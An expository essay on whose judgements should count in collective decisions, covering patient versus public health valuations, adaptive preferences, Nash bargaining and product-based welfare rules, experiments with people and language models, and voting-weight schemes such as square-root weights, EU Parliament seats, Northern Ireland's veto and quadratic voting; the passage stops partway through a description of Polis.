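The usual gap between patients and the public can reverse for pain. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, asked 2,656 people to value life with either mild or severe chronic pain. People in severe pain gave lower values to both than people without pain did. The researchers had predicted this because they expected outsiders to underestimate conditions with no visible signs. A South Korean analysis, *Relative importance of the EQ-5D five dimensions among patients with chronic diseases*,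 found that patients, unlike the general public, considered pain, anxiety and depression more serious than difficulties with washing or everyday activities. If healthy people overestimate how bad some conditions are and underestimate others, no single correction to their answers will work.

Health agencies disagree about whom to ask how good or bad a state of health is. NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England and Wales, uses the public's values. According to NICE's *Better data for better decisions*, these reflect what society considers important about quality of life. ABPI's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, from the British drug industry's trade body, describes NICE's move to a new set of values in 2026. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* reports that the new set comes from asking 1,200 members of the public. They rated the worst state of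 health in the questionnaire at −0.57, according to OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*. The negative value means they considered it worse than being dead, although few of them can have experienced it. Sweden's pharmaceutical benefits agency instead prefers values from people who have the condition.

The usual reasons for asking the public rather than patients are that taxpayers fund the treatments, that anyone might fall ill, and that patients have a vested interest. Helgesson and colleagues doubt the last reason, since patients who rate their health highly make a cure look less valuable. They also argue that the point about taxpayers is relevant to who should decide how to spend the money, not to who knows what an illness is like. On the second question they favour patients, though not conclusively.

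The same distinction weakens the argument that people who suffer should get extra votes because of what they know. John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people several votes each. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject his plan because expertise gives nobody the right to represent other people's interests, though experts may still have more influence by persuading voters with good reasons. By this reasoning, a patient who knows how bad chronic pain is should have a chance to tell everyone else, but her knowledge alone does not entitle her to a second vote.

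### When deprived people ask for too little

A paralysed cyclist who takes up a new sport may have learned to live well. Adaptation is more worrying when people stop wanting things they ought to have. Jon Elster compared such *adaptive preferences* to those of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Sen argued that people deprived for a long time may learn to be content with very little, so their wishes hide how badly off they are. Martha Nussbaum had the same concern about women who accept hunger or unequal treatment as normal. A more extreme example in the health literature is the happy slave, who prefers slavery to freedom but still has an interest in being free.

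In such cases, giving more weight to the opinions of the worst-off can harm them. Suppose a council is deciding how many hours of home care a week to provide for disabled residents. The disabled residents have given up on leaving the house and ask for 5 hours, although 20 would let them work and see friends. Other residents imagine being in their place and suggest 15. If the council averages the two groups' answers with equal weight, it provides 10 hours, but if it triples the weight of the disabled residents' answer, it provides only 7.5.

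The harm can also build up over time. Angell and Huseby imagine a disadvantaged voter who supports a president with mistaken ideas about justice. The president's policies make him worse off, so a system that favours the worse off gives him more votes at the next election, which he uses to re-elect her. This gives even prioritarians a reason to oppose extra votes for the worst-off, though it does not show that poor voters are wrong more often than rich ones.

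The council could ignore what the residents say and provide whatever would benefit them most. Nussbaum's own approach is partly similar, since it lists basic capabilities that everyone should have, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings. But someone then has to judge what would benefit the residents, and the studies of colostomies and pain suggest that outsiders often judge badly. Overruling people also goes against their interest in being recognized as autonomous, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey count among the interests that a theory of justice has to respect. They call adaptive preferences a particularly difficult case.

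The council might do better to offer the residents 20 hours for six months and then ask again. If they want to keep the extra care, their first answer probably reflected low expectations. If they go back to 5 hours, the council has more reason to respect their choice. But the trial isn't a neutral test, because it may change what the residents want as well as inform them.

### The verdict of someone in agony

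Extreme suffering raises the same problem more acutely. A person in agony may be willing to give up anything for relief, including years of life or other people's welfare, and may regret this an hour later. One view is that only she knows how bad the pain is, so only her judgment is informed. The opposite view is that the pain takes up all her attention, so she can't consider anything else she values.

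Someone in agony may misjudge how much other things matter, but waiting until the pain has stopped doesn't necessarily give a better judgment, because she may then misjudge how bad the pain was. Several articles in the review by Helgesson and colleagues report that people remember an experience mainly by its worst moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. A patient might therefore remember an hour of severe pain as worse than the same hour followed by thirty minutes of milder pain, even though the second experience involves more pain.

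Anyone who trusts sufferers because of their experience also has to consider people who have known extreme happiness. In *Is my suffering focus a bias based on unfamiliarity with superhappiness?*, Brian Tomasik, who gives priority to preventing extreme suffering, takes up this challenge. He says his strongest reason for this priority is how horrible torture seems compared with any good experience. Carl Shulman had objected that human experience is one-sided. An animal loses far more chances to reproduce from a deadly injury than it gains from a single mating, so evolution probably made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. Other minds need not share this limitation, and someone who had experienced both extremes might care more about happiness.

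Tomasik accepts that intense happiness on this scale is possible and that experiencing it would probably make him value it more, but he denies that this gives him a reason to change his mind now. He thinks being happy is largely a matter of wanting a state of mind to continue, so extreme happiness would change what he wants as well as teach him something. He compares this to rewiring someone's brain to feel extreme patriotism. That person might well care more about their country afterwards, but this would hardly show that they had been wrong before. Tomasik says he would refuse a million years of extreme happiness if he had to endure one hour of extreme suffering to get it.

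This reply counts equally against giving sufferers special authority. Tomasik defines suffering as wanting to end one's current state of mind, so being tortured would also change a person's motives, in the opposite direction. He thinks severe inflammation of the oesophagus in his teens may have contributed to his views. Either extreme experiences are evidence about value, in which case the judgments of people who have felt extreme bliss count too, or they merely change what people want, in which case agony gives nobody special insight. Tomasik can accept the second option because he doesn't claim to know better than others. He regards his values as a product of his history and chooses to keep them.

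The difficulty would remain even with a large panel. Tomasik discusses a proposal by Luke Muehlhauser in which thousands of copies of one person have different experiences and then advise the original on what to value. If most copies had experienced extreme happiness, they would probably recommend creating more of it, and the other copies might think the majority had been corrupted. If only a few had experienced it, the advice could be the reverse. Whoever chose the mix of experiences would largely determine the result, just as a health agency does when it decides whether to survey current patients, former patients or the public.

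There may still be a moral reason to side with sufferers. Tomasik also argues that someone in agony wants it to stop, whereas a blissful being who is never created has no unmet wish. This argument is about whose wishes matter and does not depend on sufferers being better informed.

He also describes a world in which 99.99% of conscious creatures feel neither happiness nor suffering but desperately want more paperclips. The remaining 0.01% can suffer and mainly want to avoid extreme suffering. A switch can either reduce extreme suffering or make paperclips, and Tomasik would use it to reduce suffering. If all these preferences were equally strong, a voting rule would reach the same result only if it gave each creature that can suffer more than 9,999 votes. Tomasik is explaining what he himself would do, not proposing such a rule, and a paperclip lover could use the same reasoning to make paperclips.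 Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle might support the minority without giving extra votes for suffering itself, because under that principle a strong desire for something is not enough to give anyone a stake.

### Speaking for animals and future people

The third argument, that other people outvote sufferers or decide without them, applies most strongly to those who cannot vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think their principle of power follows from a more basic one, that everyone's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to their stakes. Adults who can judge their own interests should represent themselves. Children and people with severe cognitive disabilities should have as much power as their abilities allow, and trustees should use the rest on their behalf. The trustee should be whoever is most likely to take proper account of the person's interests, so different decisions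 can call for different trustees. Parents may be the best trustees for a child's immediate needs, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey see no reason to give them extra votes on the country's long-term future.

They suggest that the whole electorate should represent future generations and, on major political questions, children too. But if all voters receive an equal share of the extra votes and cast them as they cast their own, the outcome stays the same. Suppose 100 voters share 900 votes for future people, so that each has ten votes instead of one. A result of 60 to 40 becomes 600 to 400. The extra votes can change the outcome only if voters cast them differently from their own, or if the votes go to a smaller group of trustees.

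A small group of trustees voting for animals or future people could become extremely powerful. Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention animals only briefly, but in 2007 American farms raised about thirty meat chickens for every American. If each chicken had a tenth as much at stake in a farming law as a person does, the chickens' trustees would have three times as much voting power as all the people in the country. Future people could outnumber present voters by far more. Who holds most of the power would then depend on who appoints the trustees.

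Experience with patients gives some reason to think trustees can learn. On one of the scales Peeters examined, professionals and people close to patients gave values similar to those of patients, while the general public gave lower ones. She suggests this is because the professionals and people close to patients had spent time with them. Doctors and relatives can also ask patients whether they have understood them correctly. Trustees for chickens or for people who will be born in 500 years cannot do this, so their mistakes may go unnoticed.

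Even a well-informed trustee would have to make moral judgements that the beings they represent have not made. Suppose trustees are voting on whether to settle other planets, where trillions might live happily and some would suffer terribly. A trustee who gives lexical priority to preventing extreme suffering would vote against, while one who thinks happiness can compensate for such suffering might vote in favour. Both could sincerely claim to speak for future beings, and the people whose existence depends on the vote could not correct them.

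Very few proposals explicitly give sufferers a veto or extra votes over the long-term future. Vinding's principle comes close, but it is a standard for judging outcomes, not a voting rule. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem allows any finite degree of priority for the worst-off, so enough other people could still outvote them.

A veto would also need a rule for what happens when sufferers disagree. One survivor of severe burns might think that no future could be worth the risk of such pain, while another is glad to have lived and wants humanity to continue. If both had a veto, the first could block any plan to continue and the second any plan to stop. The outcome would then depend on the default, and if humanity carries on by default, the first survivor's veto would not prevent the suffering she fears.

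## Multiplying instead of adding

Anyone who can block a decision has some power over its terms, and how much depends on what happens if nobody agrees. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash asked what agreement two rational people would reach if each could refuse and take a known *fallback outcome* instead. His answer is the agreement that gives the largest product when the two people's gains over the fallback are multiplied, whereas Harsanyi's rule adds utilities.

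### Nash's four conditions

Nash required a solution to meet four conditions. It must be efficient, meaning that no other available agreement is better for one person and at least as good for the other. It must be symmetrical, meaning that two people in interchangeable positions gain equally. Changing the unit or zero point of one person's utility scale must not change the agreement they reach. Finally, removing agreements they would not have chosen must not change which one they choose. Economists call this last condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but unlike Arrow's condition of the same name, it concerns removing options.

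Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. It picks the agreement that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the two people's utilities under the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities under the fallback.

*Resource-rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater and colleagues, gives the example of two people dividing ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Suppose neither gets anything unless they agree. Giving all the tokens to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person has no reason to accept that. If the first person gets *x* tokens, the product of their gains is *x* × 2(10 − *x*), which is largest when each person gets five tokens.

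The four conditions lead to the same answer without any multiplication. If we rescale the second person's utility so that a token counts as 1 for her too, the two people are interchangeable. Symmetry and efficiency then give them five tokens each, and rescaling cannot change the agreement.

The fourth condition is the most disputed. Suppose the first person can use at most five tokens. An equal split is still possible, so by Nash's condition the two should still choose it. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, used different axioms to derive a different unique solution, in which each person gets the same fraction of the most they could get. That maximum is now five tokens for the first person and ten for the second, so they get about 3.3 and 6.7. Bargainers can therefore accept reasonable axioms without having to maximise the product.

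### Ranking policies by their products

Nash's theory was about bargains between two people. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, extended it to rank options for a whole society. They replaced the fallback with an "origin", one of the worst states for everybody, and measured utilities from there. They then proved that ranking options by the product of these utilities satisfies several criteria they had set out for a reasonable social ranking.

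If every group in the health department's example has a fallback of 0, the product ranks the policies as the prioritarian formula does with α set at 1. Z has the highest product at 144,000, followed by Y at 132,651 and X at 10,201. The logarithms of the utilities add up to 11.88 for Z, 11.80 for Y and 9.23 for X, which gives the same order.

The logarithm of utility rises by the same amount each time utility doubles, so raising Group 3 from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising Group 1 from 101 to 202. Moving from Y to Z raises Groups 1 and 2 by about 18% each and lowers Group 3 by about 22%, and the two gains together slightly outweigh the loss. If an option leaves anyone at the fallback, its product is zero, no matter how much everyone else gains.

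In *Bentham or Nash?*, Ng (1981) objected that a barely perceptible change for someone with very low welfare could outweigh enormous changes for other people. For instance, raising one person's welfare from 0.001 to 0.002 would make up for cutting another's from 100 to 50.

Few policies will raise this problem if the origin is as bad as Nakamura and Kaneko assume. But a very low origin also removes most of the priority for the worst-off. When everyone is far above zero, gains and losses are small percentages of each person's utility, and the product ranks options in almost the same way as the sum. This is why X overtook Z when we added 100 to every utility in the health example.

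The product does avoid one difficulty with the sum. Tripling Group 3's utilities changed the sum's choice from X to Y, but it triples all three products, so Z still wins. A planner who multiplies doesn't need to know how a unit of Group 3's utility compares with a unit of Group 1's. She does need to know each group's fallback, which can matter just as much. Suppose the fallback stays at 0 for Groups 1 and 2 but varies for Group 3:

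| Group 3's fallback | X | Y | Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | 316,231 | 210,681 | 252,000 | X |
| 0 | 10,201 | 132,651 | 144,000 | Z |
| 20 | refused | 80,631 | 72,000 | Y |

If Group 3's fallback is 20, it would refuse X, which gives it only 1. If its fallback is −30, perhaps because its only clinic will close unless the groups agree, maximizing the product selects X, so Group 3 gets the least when it most needs an agreement. Maximin ignores the fallback and selects Y in all three cases.

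Nash also let people agree on lotteries. With all fallbacks at 0, a lottery with a 34% chance of X and a 66% chance of Y gives Groups 1 and 2 an expected utility of 68 each and Group 3 one of 34. The product is 157,216, which is higher than Z's. The bargainers would therefore accept roughly a one-in-three chance that Group 3 ends up with 1. A planner who multiplies the utilities within each possible outcome, then averages the products, would still choose Z.

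### Asking people for the best compromise

Moore and colleagues tested whether people prefer the product or the sum when they judge a policy that affects others. They recruited American adults through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 646 of 3,239 people who passed a chart-reading test. Participants imagined that their local health department wanted advice on three proposals that would affect three groups of equal size. The proposals would shorten waits for an appointment, shorten journeys, lower costs or lengthen lives.

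In the main scenarios, every outcome was 1, 51 or 101. The sum and the product selected different proposals in 162 of 19,657 such scenarios (0.8%), compared with about 17% of scenarios whose outcomes were drawn at random from 1 to 101. The researchers sampled 18 of the main scenarios in which the two rules disagreed and 16 in which they agreed. Each of the four conditions had 102 participants, and every participant judged four scenarios.

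One group of participants saw only numbers. A second group also saw bar charts in which the area of a proposal's bars represented the sum. A third saw three-dimensional boxes whose volume represented the product, and a fourth saw both kinds of chart. The first three columns of figures below show what participants chose when the rules disagreed. The last column shows how often they chose the option both rules favoured when the rules agreed, leaving out ties.

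| Visual aid | Product's choice | Sum's choice | Remaining option | Shared choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 76% | 12% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% | 15% | 64% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% | 16% | 76% |
| No chart | 54% | 17% | 29% | 42% |

The charts do not seem to have pushed people towards the rule they illustrated, since the product did best with the chart designed to represent the sum. The result without charts is weaker evidence, because these participants found the shared choice only 42% of the time. Random guessing would have found it 33% of the time, so many of them may have struggled with the numbers. Moore and colleagues saw the same preference for the product in the random scenarios, which they tested on people without charts.

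They also compared the product with a rule that takes the total and subtracts a penalty for the gaps between groups. Participants preferred the product's choice at every penalty size where the two rules disagreed. At two intermediate sizes, the rules made the same choice in every scenario tested, so the experiment cannot show which one people were following.

Participants also strongly preferred the product to maximin, but the main scenarios are poorly suited to this comparison. When every outcome is 1, 51 or 101, the proposal with the largest product always has the highest minimum, though others may tie with it. The random scenarios are more informative because they include choices like the one between Y and Z, where the proposal with the larger product has a lower minimum but larger gains elsewhere.

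Moore and colleagues applied both rules to three existing collections of moral judgements to find out how often the choice of rule matters outside the laboratory. The rules gave different answers in 1,521 of 98,694 cases in one collection, 3 of 291 in another and 89 of 12,600 in the third. The researchers call these figures rough because the number of differences depends heavily on how one turns the judgements into utilities.

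### Language models in 2024

Moore and colleagues gave the same task to language models available by 2024, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. When the rules led to different choices in the main scenarios, GPT-4 chose the option with the largest product in 83% to 93% of cases, depending on the description, and never chose the one with the largest sum. Claude 3 Opus gave similar results, while the older model davinci-002 did no better than chance.

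But when the rules agreed, GPT-4 chose the proposal they favored only 40% to 45% of the time, except when the prompt described the volume calculation, which raised the figure to 65%. A model that multiplied utilities would have chosen it every time. GPT-4 could usually identify the proposal with the largest area or volume when asked to, so the arithmetic was not too hard for it. In the random scenarios, it beat chance in every condition. Later models may behave differently, but these results show that matching people's answers in one kind of case does not establish that a model uses the same rule.

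### What a preference for the product proves

The same caution applies to the human participants. With outcomes of 1, 51 and 101, the sum and the product give strictly opposite rankings only when one proposal gives two groups 101 and the third 1, and the other gives all three 51, as in the choice between X and Y. Someone could choose Y because she multiplies utilities, applies maximin, or wants to guarantee everyone at least 40. Moore and colleagues doubt that people were doing complicated multiplication in their heads, and leave open how participants reached their answers.

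Even a utilitarian could choose Y. The numbers stood for dollars, days, minutes and years rather than welfare, and she may think that the first fifty dollars off a medical bill help a patient more than the next fifty. Adding up welfare could then favour 51 for everyone, just as it usually favours sharing money. Including outcomes other than money makes this explanation less likely to cover every case but doesn't rule it out, since the fortieth minute saved on a journey may also matter less than the first.

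The wording of the question also matters. Participants had to find the "best compromise", which suggests each side should give something up. Moore and colleagues' instructions to the language models even mentioned accepting a slightly worse outcome to "best balance the desires of the group". Someone could think Y is the best compromise but X would do the most good.

In the experiments, every group also had the same fallback, so none had a stronger bargaining position than another. The results therefore don't show whether people would still favour the product when one group desperately needs a deal, as in the table of fallbacks above. Moore and colleagues put the fallback at 1 in one place and measure gains from 0 in another, but Y beats X either way.

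### Moral judgement as imagined bargaining

Levine and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the compromise experiments, have a theory of why people's judgements might match the product. They call it *resource-rational contractualism*. Contractualism is the family of views that base morality on what people would agree to. Under the resource-rational version, the ideal is to choose the arrangement that rational bargainers would accept, but bargaining over everything would take too much time and effort, so people use shortcuts.

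One shortcut is to imagine what the other person would agree to, or recall what people agreed to in similar cases, instead of asking. Another is to settle on a general standard rather than a solution for one occasion. The standard can be about welfare, such as helping others when it requires little sacrifice, or about actions, such as not reading other people's letters. Levine and colleagues therefore regard much of what psychologists call utilitarian and duty-based thinking as approximations to bargaining that take less effort.

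The theory also explains how people make exceptions to rules. Flatmates who have banned noise after eleven may all tolerate it on New Year's Eve, since they would have agreed to that exception if anyone had raised it. But bargaining may not be the only explanation for such shortcuts. Lieder, Cheung and Maier reply in *What is Morality for?* that other moral theories can also be combined with the assumption that people have limited time and effort. A ban on noise might equally be a low-effort way to approximate whatever produces the most welfare.

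Le Pargneux and Cushman's *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power* provides more direct evidence that people take bargaining positions into account. It reports five experiments with 3,025 participants. In one story, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. To get both back, one of them must climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. Sam has the stronger position because he loses little if they do nothing. Across such stories, participants thought it more appropriate for the person in the stronger position to ask the other to do the unpleasant job than the reverse. The size of the advantage did not seem to matter.

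These judgements also fit the simpler principle that whoever benefits most from a job should do it. Frank can accept this without thinking that powerful people deserve better terms in general. *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions* (Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman) notes that earlier research found widespread support for equal division, and suggests that people's judgements depend on whether the logic of bargaining drives the interaction.

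### Agreements that people consider immoral

Levine and colleagues acknowledge that bargaining theory can justify exploitation. Suppose a worker and an employer can earn 100 a day together, and each person's utility equals the money they get. Without an agreement, the employer would earn 60 and the worker nothing. The Nash solution divides the extra 40 equally, so the worker gets 20 and the employer 80. Both gain, but many people would object that the employer is taking advantage of the worker's desperation. Levine and colleagues say their theory largely does not explain the belief that people have equal rights regardless of bargaining power. They add that many people are also drawn to the view that any arrangement is acceptable if everyone agrees to it.

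*Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, a 2026 commentary on the theory by Malter and Metcalfe, reports participants' judgements of two scenarios with "rational" solutions. In one, over 80% considered the Nash outcome immoral, and in the other, "immoral" was the most common answer. This is strong evidence against treating every rational agreement as moral. It counts less clearly against maximising the product, because the commentary covers only two scenarios and also refers to Nash equilibria, which need not maximise any product. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

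Another commentary, Rompikuntla and Shivnekar's *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, argues that explaining judgements about unequal parties requires standards of fairness that go beyond strategic self-interest. Levine and colleagues replied to 27 commentaries in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026), using the criticisms to revise the theory and clarify its limits. They had already conceded in their original article that agreement-based reasoning does not account for every moral judgement.

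These objections matter more if the theory is supposed to guide decisions as well as explain how people think. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), for example, recommends it for AI systems. Any adviser that imagined what the worker and employer would agree to, given their actual positions, would recommend a wage of 20.

A planner could still multiply people's gains but measure them from a fallback she considers fair, instead of the one people actually face. If she thinks nobody should have to live on less than 30 a day, she can set the worker's fallback at 30, and the Nash solution becomes 35 for the worker and 65 for the employer. The state could get the same result by paying unemployed people 30. Either way, the higher wage depends on a judgement about what people are owed without a deal, which does not follow from Nash's conditions.

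## Voting weights for small groups

In the health department's example, the Nash product protected Group 3 partly because all three groups were the same size. Suppose Groups 1, 2 and 3 make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the population, with every fallback at 0. If a planner multiplies the utilities of all the individuals, each group's utility appears once for every member. The product then ranks options in the same order as a geometric mean weighted by population share, which for X is 101^0.6 × 101^0.3 × 1^0.1.

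| What counts equally | X | Y | Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person | 63.7 | 51 | 57.6 | X |
| Each group | 21.7 | 51 | 52.4 | Z |

If each person has equal weight, the product rule selects X whenever Group 3 makes up less than about 12% of the population. The rule still rules out any option that leaves someone at exactly 0, but it allows Group 3 to drop to 1. The planner can get Z back by weighting the groups equally, but each member of Group 3 then counts six times as much as each member of Group 1.

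Extra weight for small groups is hard to defend as a claim about welfare. A broken leg doesn't hurt more because the patient belongs to a small group. Maximin selects Y because Group 3 is badly off, and it would do the same if the group had millions of members. The case for extra weight is stronger when the groups are voting, because a small group whose interests differ from everyone else's can lose every vote for decades, even on matters that hardly affect anyone else. Another argument for giving small groups more than their share of votes treats every person as equal.

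### The square-root rule

In many international bodies, each country has one delegate who casts a single vote for everyone at home. Lionel Penrose argued in 1946, during the planning of the United Nations, that weighting these votes in proportion to population would give people in large countries too much influence. As *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (2012) explains, his rule gives the delegate of a country with four times another's population only twice the chance of deciding the outcome.

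The argument starts inside one country. Suppose it has n = 2j + 1 voters, and the delegate follows the majority. A voter is decisive only if the other 2j voters split evenly. If each of them votes as though tossing a fair coin, the chance of an even split is

C(2j, j) / 2^(2j) ≈ 0.8 / √n,

where C(2j, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of 2j. The chance is 50% with three voters, about 8% with 101 and about 0.8% with 10,001. A hundredfold increase in size therefore makes each voter about ten times less likely to be decisive, not a hundred times.

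A voter's influence on the final decision is this chance multiplied by the chance that her delegate is decisive in the international vote. For all voters to have equal influence, the delegate's chance has to be proportional to √n. If there are many delegates and none dominates, a delegate's chance of being decisive is roughly proportional to the delegate's weight, so the weights should also be proportional to √n, which gives a country with 100 times the population of another ten times its weight.

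*Voting in the European Union* applies this rule to the Council of the EU, where each national government votes as a block. An average German has less influence on Germany's vote than an average Luxembourger has on Luxembourg's, and square-root weights compensate for the difference. Small countries get more weight per head only so that every citizen has equal influence, whichever country they belong to.

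### When members of a group vote alike

Critics have complained that Penrose models votes too much like independent coin tosses. Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, show how much depends on this assumption. They look for the weights that maximise citizens' total expected utility, the utilitarian aim, rather than those that equalise influence.

In Barberà and Jackson's first example, two countries have one citizen each and a third has three. Each citizen is equally likely to favour either of two options, independently of everyone else, and gets a utility of 1 if her side wins and −1 if it loses. With weights proportional to population, the third country decides every vote, and the expected total utility is 1.5. With one vote per country, it rises to 1.75, because the third country's citizens usually disagree. They are unanimous only a quarter of the time and otherwise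 split two to one, so the winning side there is ahead by 1.5 people on average, not three. Barberà and Jackson prove that, if preferences in different countries are independent, the best weight for a country is the expected surplus of utility on the side that wins within it.

They then divide each country into blocks of equal size, such as farmers or union members, whose members always agree with each other but not necessarily with other blocks. If blocks are the same size everywhere, large countries have more of them, and the best weights approach Penrose's square roots as the number of blocks grows. If every country has the same number of blocks, larger countries have larger blocks, and the best weights are proportional to population.

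Square-root weights can give very bad results in the second case. Suppose all 10,000 members of one group want a dam, and all members of 11 groups of 100 oppose it. The large group gets a weight of 100 and the small groups get 10 each, so 1,100 people outvote 10,000 by 110 to 100.

Barberà and Jackson compared both models with two sets of voting weights for the EU Council. The best weights for blocks of a million people explained 96% of the variation in the weights of the Nice Treaty of 2000, while population alone explained 81%. The draft constitution of 2003 made weights proportional to population. Which set of weights was better depends on how Europeans' opinions are correlated. They thought that small countries have fewer blocks than large ones, but not as few as the model with blocks of a million people implies, which would put the best weights between the two sets.

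Neither model guarantees a small group any influence. If the three countries have one, one and seven citizens who all decide independently, the largest should get a weight of about 2.2. The other two have a combined weight of 2, so they can never affect a decision. Maximising total utility sometimes requires leaving small groups without influence.

### Seats per head in the European Parliament

EU law gives small countries extra weight in the European Parliament. Seats are *degressively proportional* to population, which means larger countries have more seats but fewer per head. A decision in the Official Journal of the European Union (2023) sets a minimum of six seats and a maximum of 96 for each country. According to the European Parliament's *How are MEPs elected?*, Germany has 96 of the current 720 seats, while Malta, Luxembourg and Cyprus have six each.

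Germany had 83.5 million people at the start of 2026 (The Portugal News, 2026), or about 870,000 per seat. Malta had 574,000 a year earlier, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2026), and grew by 2.4% over the year, giving it about 98,000 people per seat. Malta has about nine times as many seats per person as Germany.

Penrose's argument can't justify this gap, because it concerns delegates who cast one vote for a whole country, whereas a country's members of the European Parliament belong to different parties and can vote against each other. Müller (2024), in *A permanent system for seat allocation in the EP*, reports that some defend the gap by appealing to the equality of states, but that critics find this unconvincing for a parliament organised around transnational parties. He prefers to defend it on the grounds that most political debate in Europe is national and members of the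 parliament connect that debate with decisions in Brussels. A country with one or two members could not send both its government parties and its opposition.

This is a reason for a minimum number of seats, but it doesn't remove the unfairness to voters in large countries. A party that does well in small countries can win more seats than a party with more votes. Germany's constitutional court cited this in 2009 in arguing that the parliament doesn't fully represent the EU's citizens.

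Under Müller's remedy, countries would keep unequal numbers of seats, while parties would get additional seats from EU-wide lists to bring their totals into line with their votes. In his example, party A wins 35% of the vote and 56 national seats, and party B wins 33% and 60. Of 20 EU-wide seats, A gets nine and B gets one, so A finishes ahead by 65 to 61. Müller thinks large countries might then accept even more seats for small ones. He proposes allocating national seats by the square root of population, with a minimum of six per country. On the figures he used, Germany would then have 12.8 times as many people per seat as Malta, up from 9.7 times.

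### Minority vetoes

A veto helps a group that would lose every vote even with more seats, and Barberà and Jackson's theory gives a way to work out when one is worth having. Suppose a country that opposes a change would lose, on average, γ times as much as a country that supports it would gain. The best threshold for passing a change is then γ/(γ + 1) of the total weight. A simple majority is enough if γ is 1, but a change needs 90% if γ is 9, so a group with slightly more than a tenth of the weight can block it. The Nice Treaty's threshold of 73.9% was about right for a γ of 3.

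By contrast, a named group with a veto keeps it even when it has little to lose. Northern Ireland has had such a system since the Good Friday Agreement of 1998. Members of its Assembly register as unionist, nationalist or other. If 30 members sign a "petition of concern", a proposal needs substantial support from both unionists and nationalists as well as an overall majority. In November 2015 the Assembly voted by 53 to 52 to allow same-sex marriage, but the motion failed because the Democratic Unionist Party had organised a petition and too few unionists were in favour. The veto protected unionists, although same-sex couples had more at stake than anyone else and had no veto.

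Unionists and nationalists also have to govern together. If the first minister or deputy first minister resigns, the other loses office too, so the largest party on either side can bring down the government. Sinn Féin's withdrawal left Northern Ireland without an executive from January 2017 to January 2020, and the Democratic Unionist Party's left it without a full one from February 2022 to February 2024. For about five years out of seven, civil servants kept services running but could not make many of the decisions ministers would have made.

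This is strong evidence that mutual vetoes can stop a government from working, but weaker evidence that majority rule would have been better. Unionists had governed alone for half a century before 1972, and many nationalists regarded that system as illegitimate. Without a veto, one side might have refused to take part. Since 2022, a petition has needed signatures from at least two parties, which makes it harder for a single party to block proposals, but this reform did not change the joint offices.

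### Paying for extra votes

A group's veto doesn't reflect how much its members care about an issue. *Quadratic voting*, which Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl proposed, lets each person show this by buying votes. In the basic scheme, as described in *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020), each voter has a supply of credits and pays the square of the number of votes she casts on an issue, so one vote costs one credit, two cost four and three cost nine.

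Suppose ten neighbours, each with 100 credits for a year's decisions, vote on whether to turn a garden into a car park. Seven of them mildly want the car park, and each uses four credits to cast two votes. The other three use the garden every day, and each uses 36 credits to cast six votes. The garden wins 18 to 14, although it would lose an ordinary vote seven to three. Each of the three has 64 credits left for other issues, and each of the seven has 96.

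Because the cost is the square of the number of votes, each further vote is more expensive. The first costs one credit, the second another three, and the third another five. Someone who cares three times as much will keep buying until a vote costs about three times as much, and so will end up with about three times as many votes. This assumes that people think rationally about their chances of changing the result. If every vote cost the same, anyone who found the first vote worth buying would keep buying until her credits ran out.

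If votes are proportional to stakes, quadratic voting gives the same result as the utilitarian sum. It therefore helps a minority only when the minority's total stake is larger than the majority's. In the health example, everyone has 50 units at stake in a vote between X and Y. Groups 1 and 2 make up 90% of the people, so they win by nine to one, however badly Group 3 will fare.

In some versions, people buy their votes with money, so a rich person may buy more votes on the car park than a poor neighbour who cares more about it. If a pound matters a tenth as much to the rich person, she will buy ten times as many votes when both have the same amount at stake. Giving everyone the same number of credits avoids this but, like Goodin and Tanasoca's equal budgets of voting power, leaves people with many urgent problems less to spend on each.

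Collusion is harder to prevent. Ten votes use 100 credits if one person casts them all, but only ten credits if ten people cast one each. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) treats this as the method's most worrying weakness, and notes that a coalition spends the fewest credits when its members divide its votes equally. Two people with different causes can also trade votes. If each spends 50 credits on each cause instead of 100 on her own, both causes get about 14 votes instead of ten. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) proves that this gain, a factor of √2, is the largest that two such voters can achieve.

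Someone who can register under ten names gets the coalition's discount on her own. Officials can check identities, but they cannot easily stop friends from agreeing how to vote. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018), which proposes a related way of funding public projects, observes that deterring collusion conflicts with building a community. The neighbours who meet in the garden every day can coordinate most easily, and a voting system that discouraged them from talking to each other would itself do harm.

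### Agreement across opinion groups

Countries and communities are groups that people can name in advance. Polis, an open-source website for public consultations, instead looks for groups in the way people vote. Taiwan used it to consult the public about regulating Uber. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain the rest of the process. The software turns the votes into a two-dimensional map that places people who vote alike near each other, then divides the map into between two and five opinion groups. It scores each statement by its *group-aware consensus*,

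P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2) × …,

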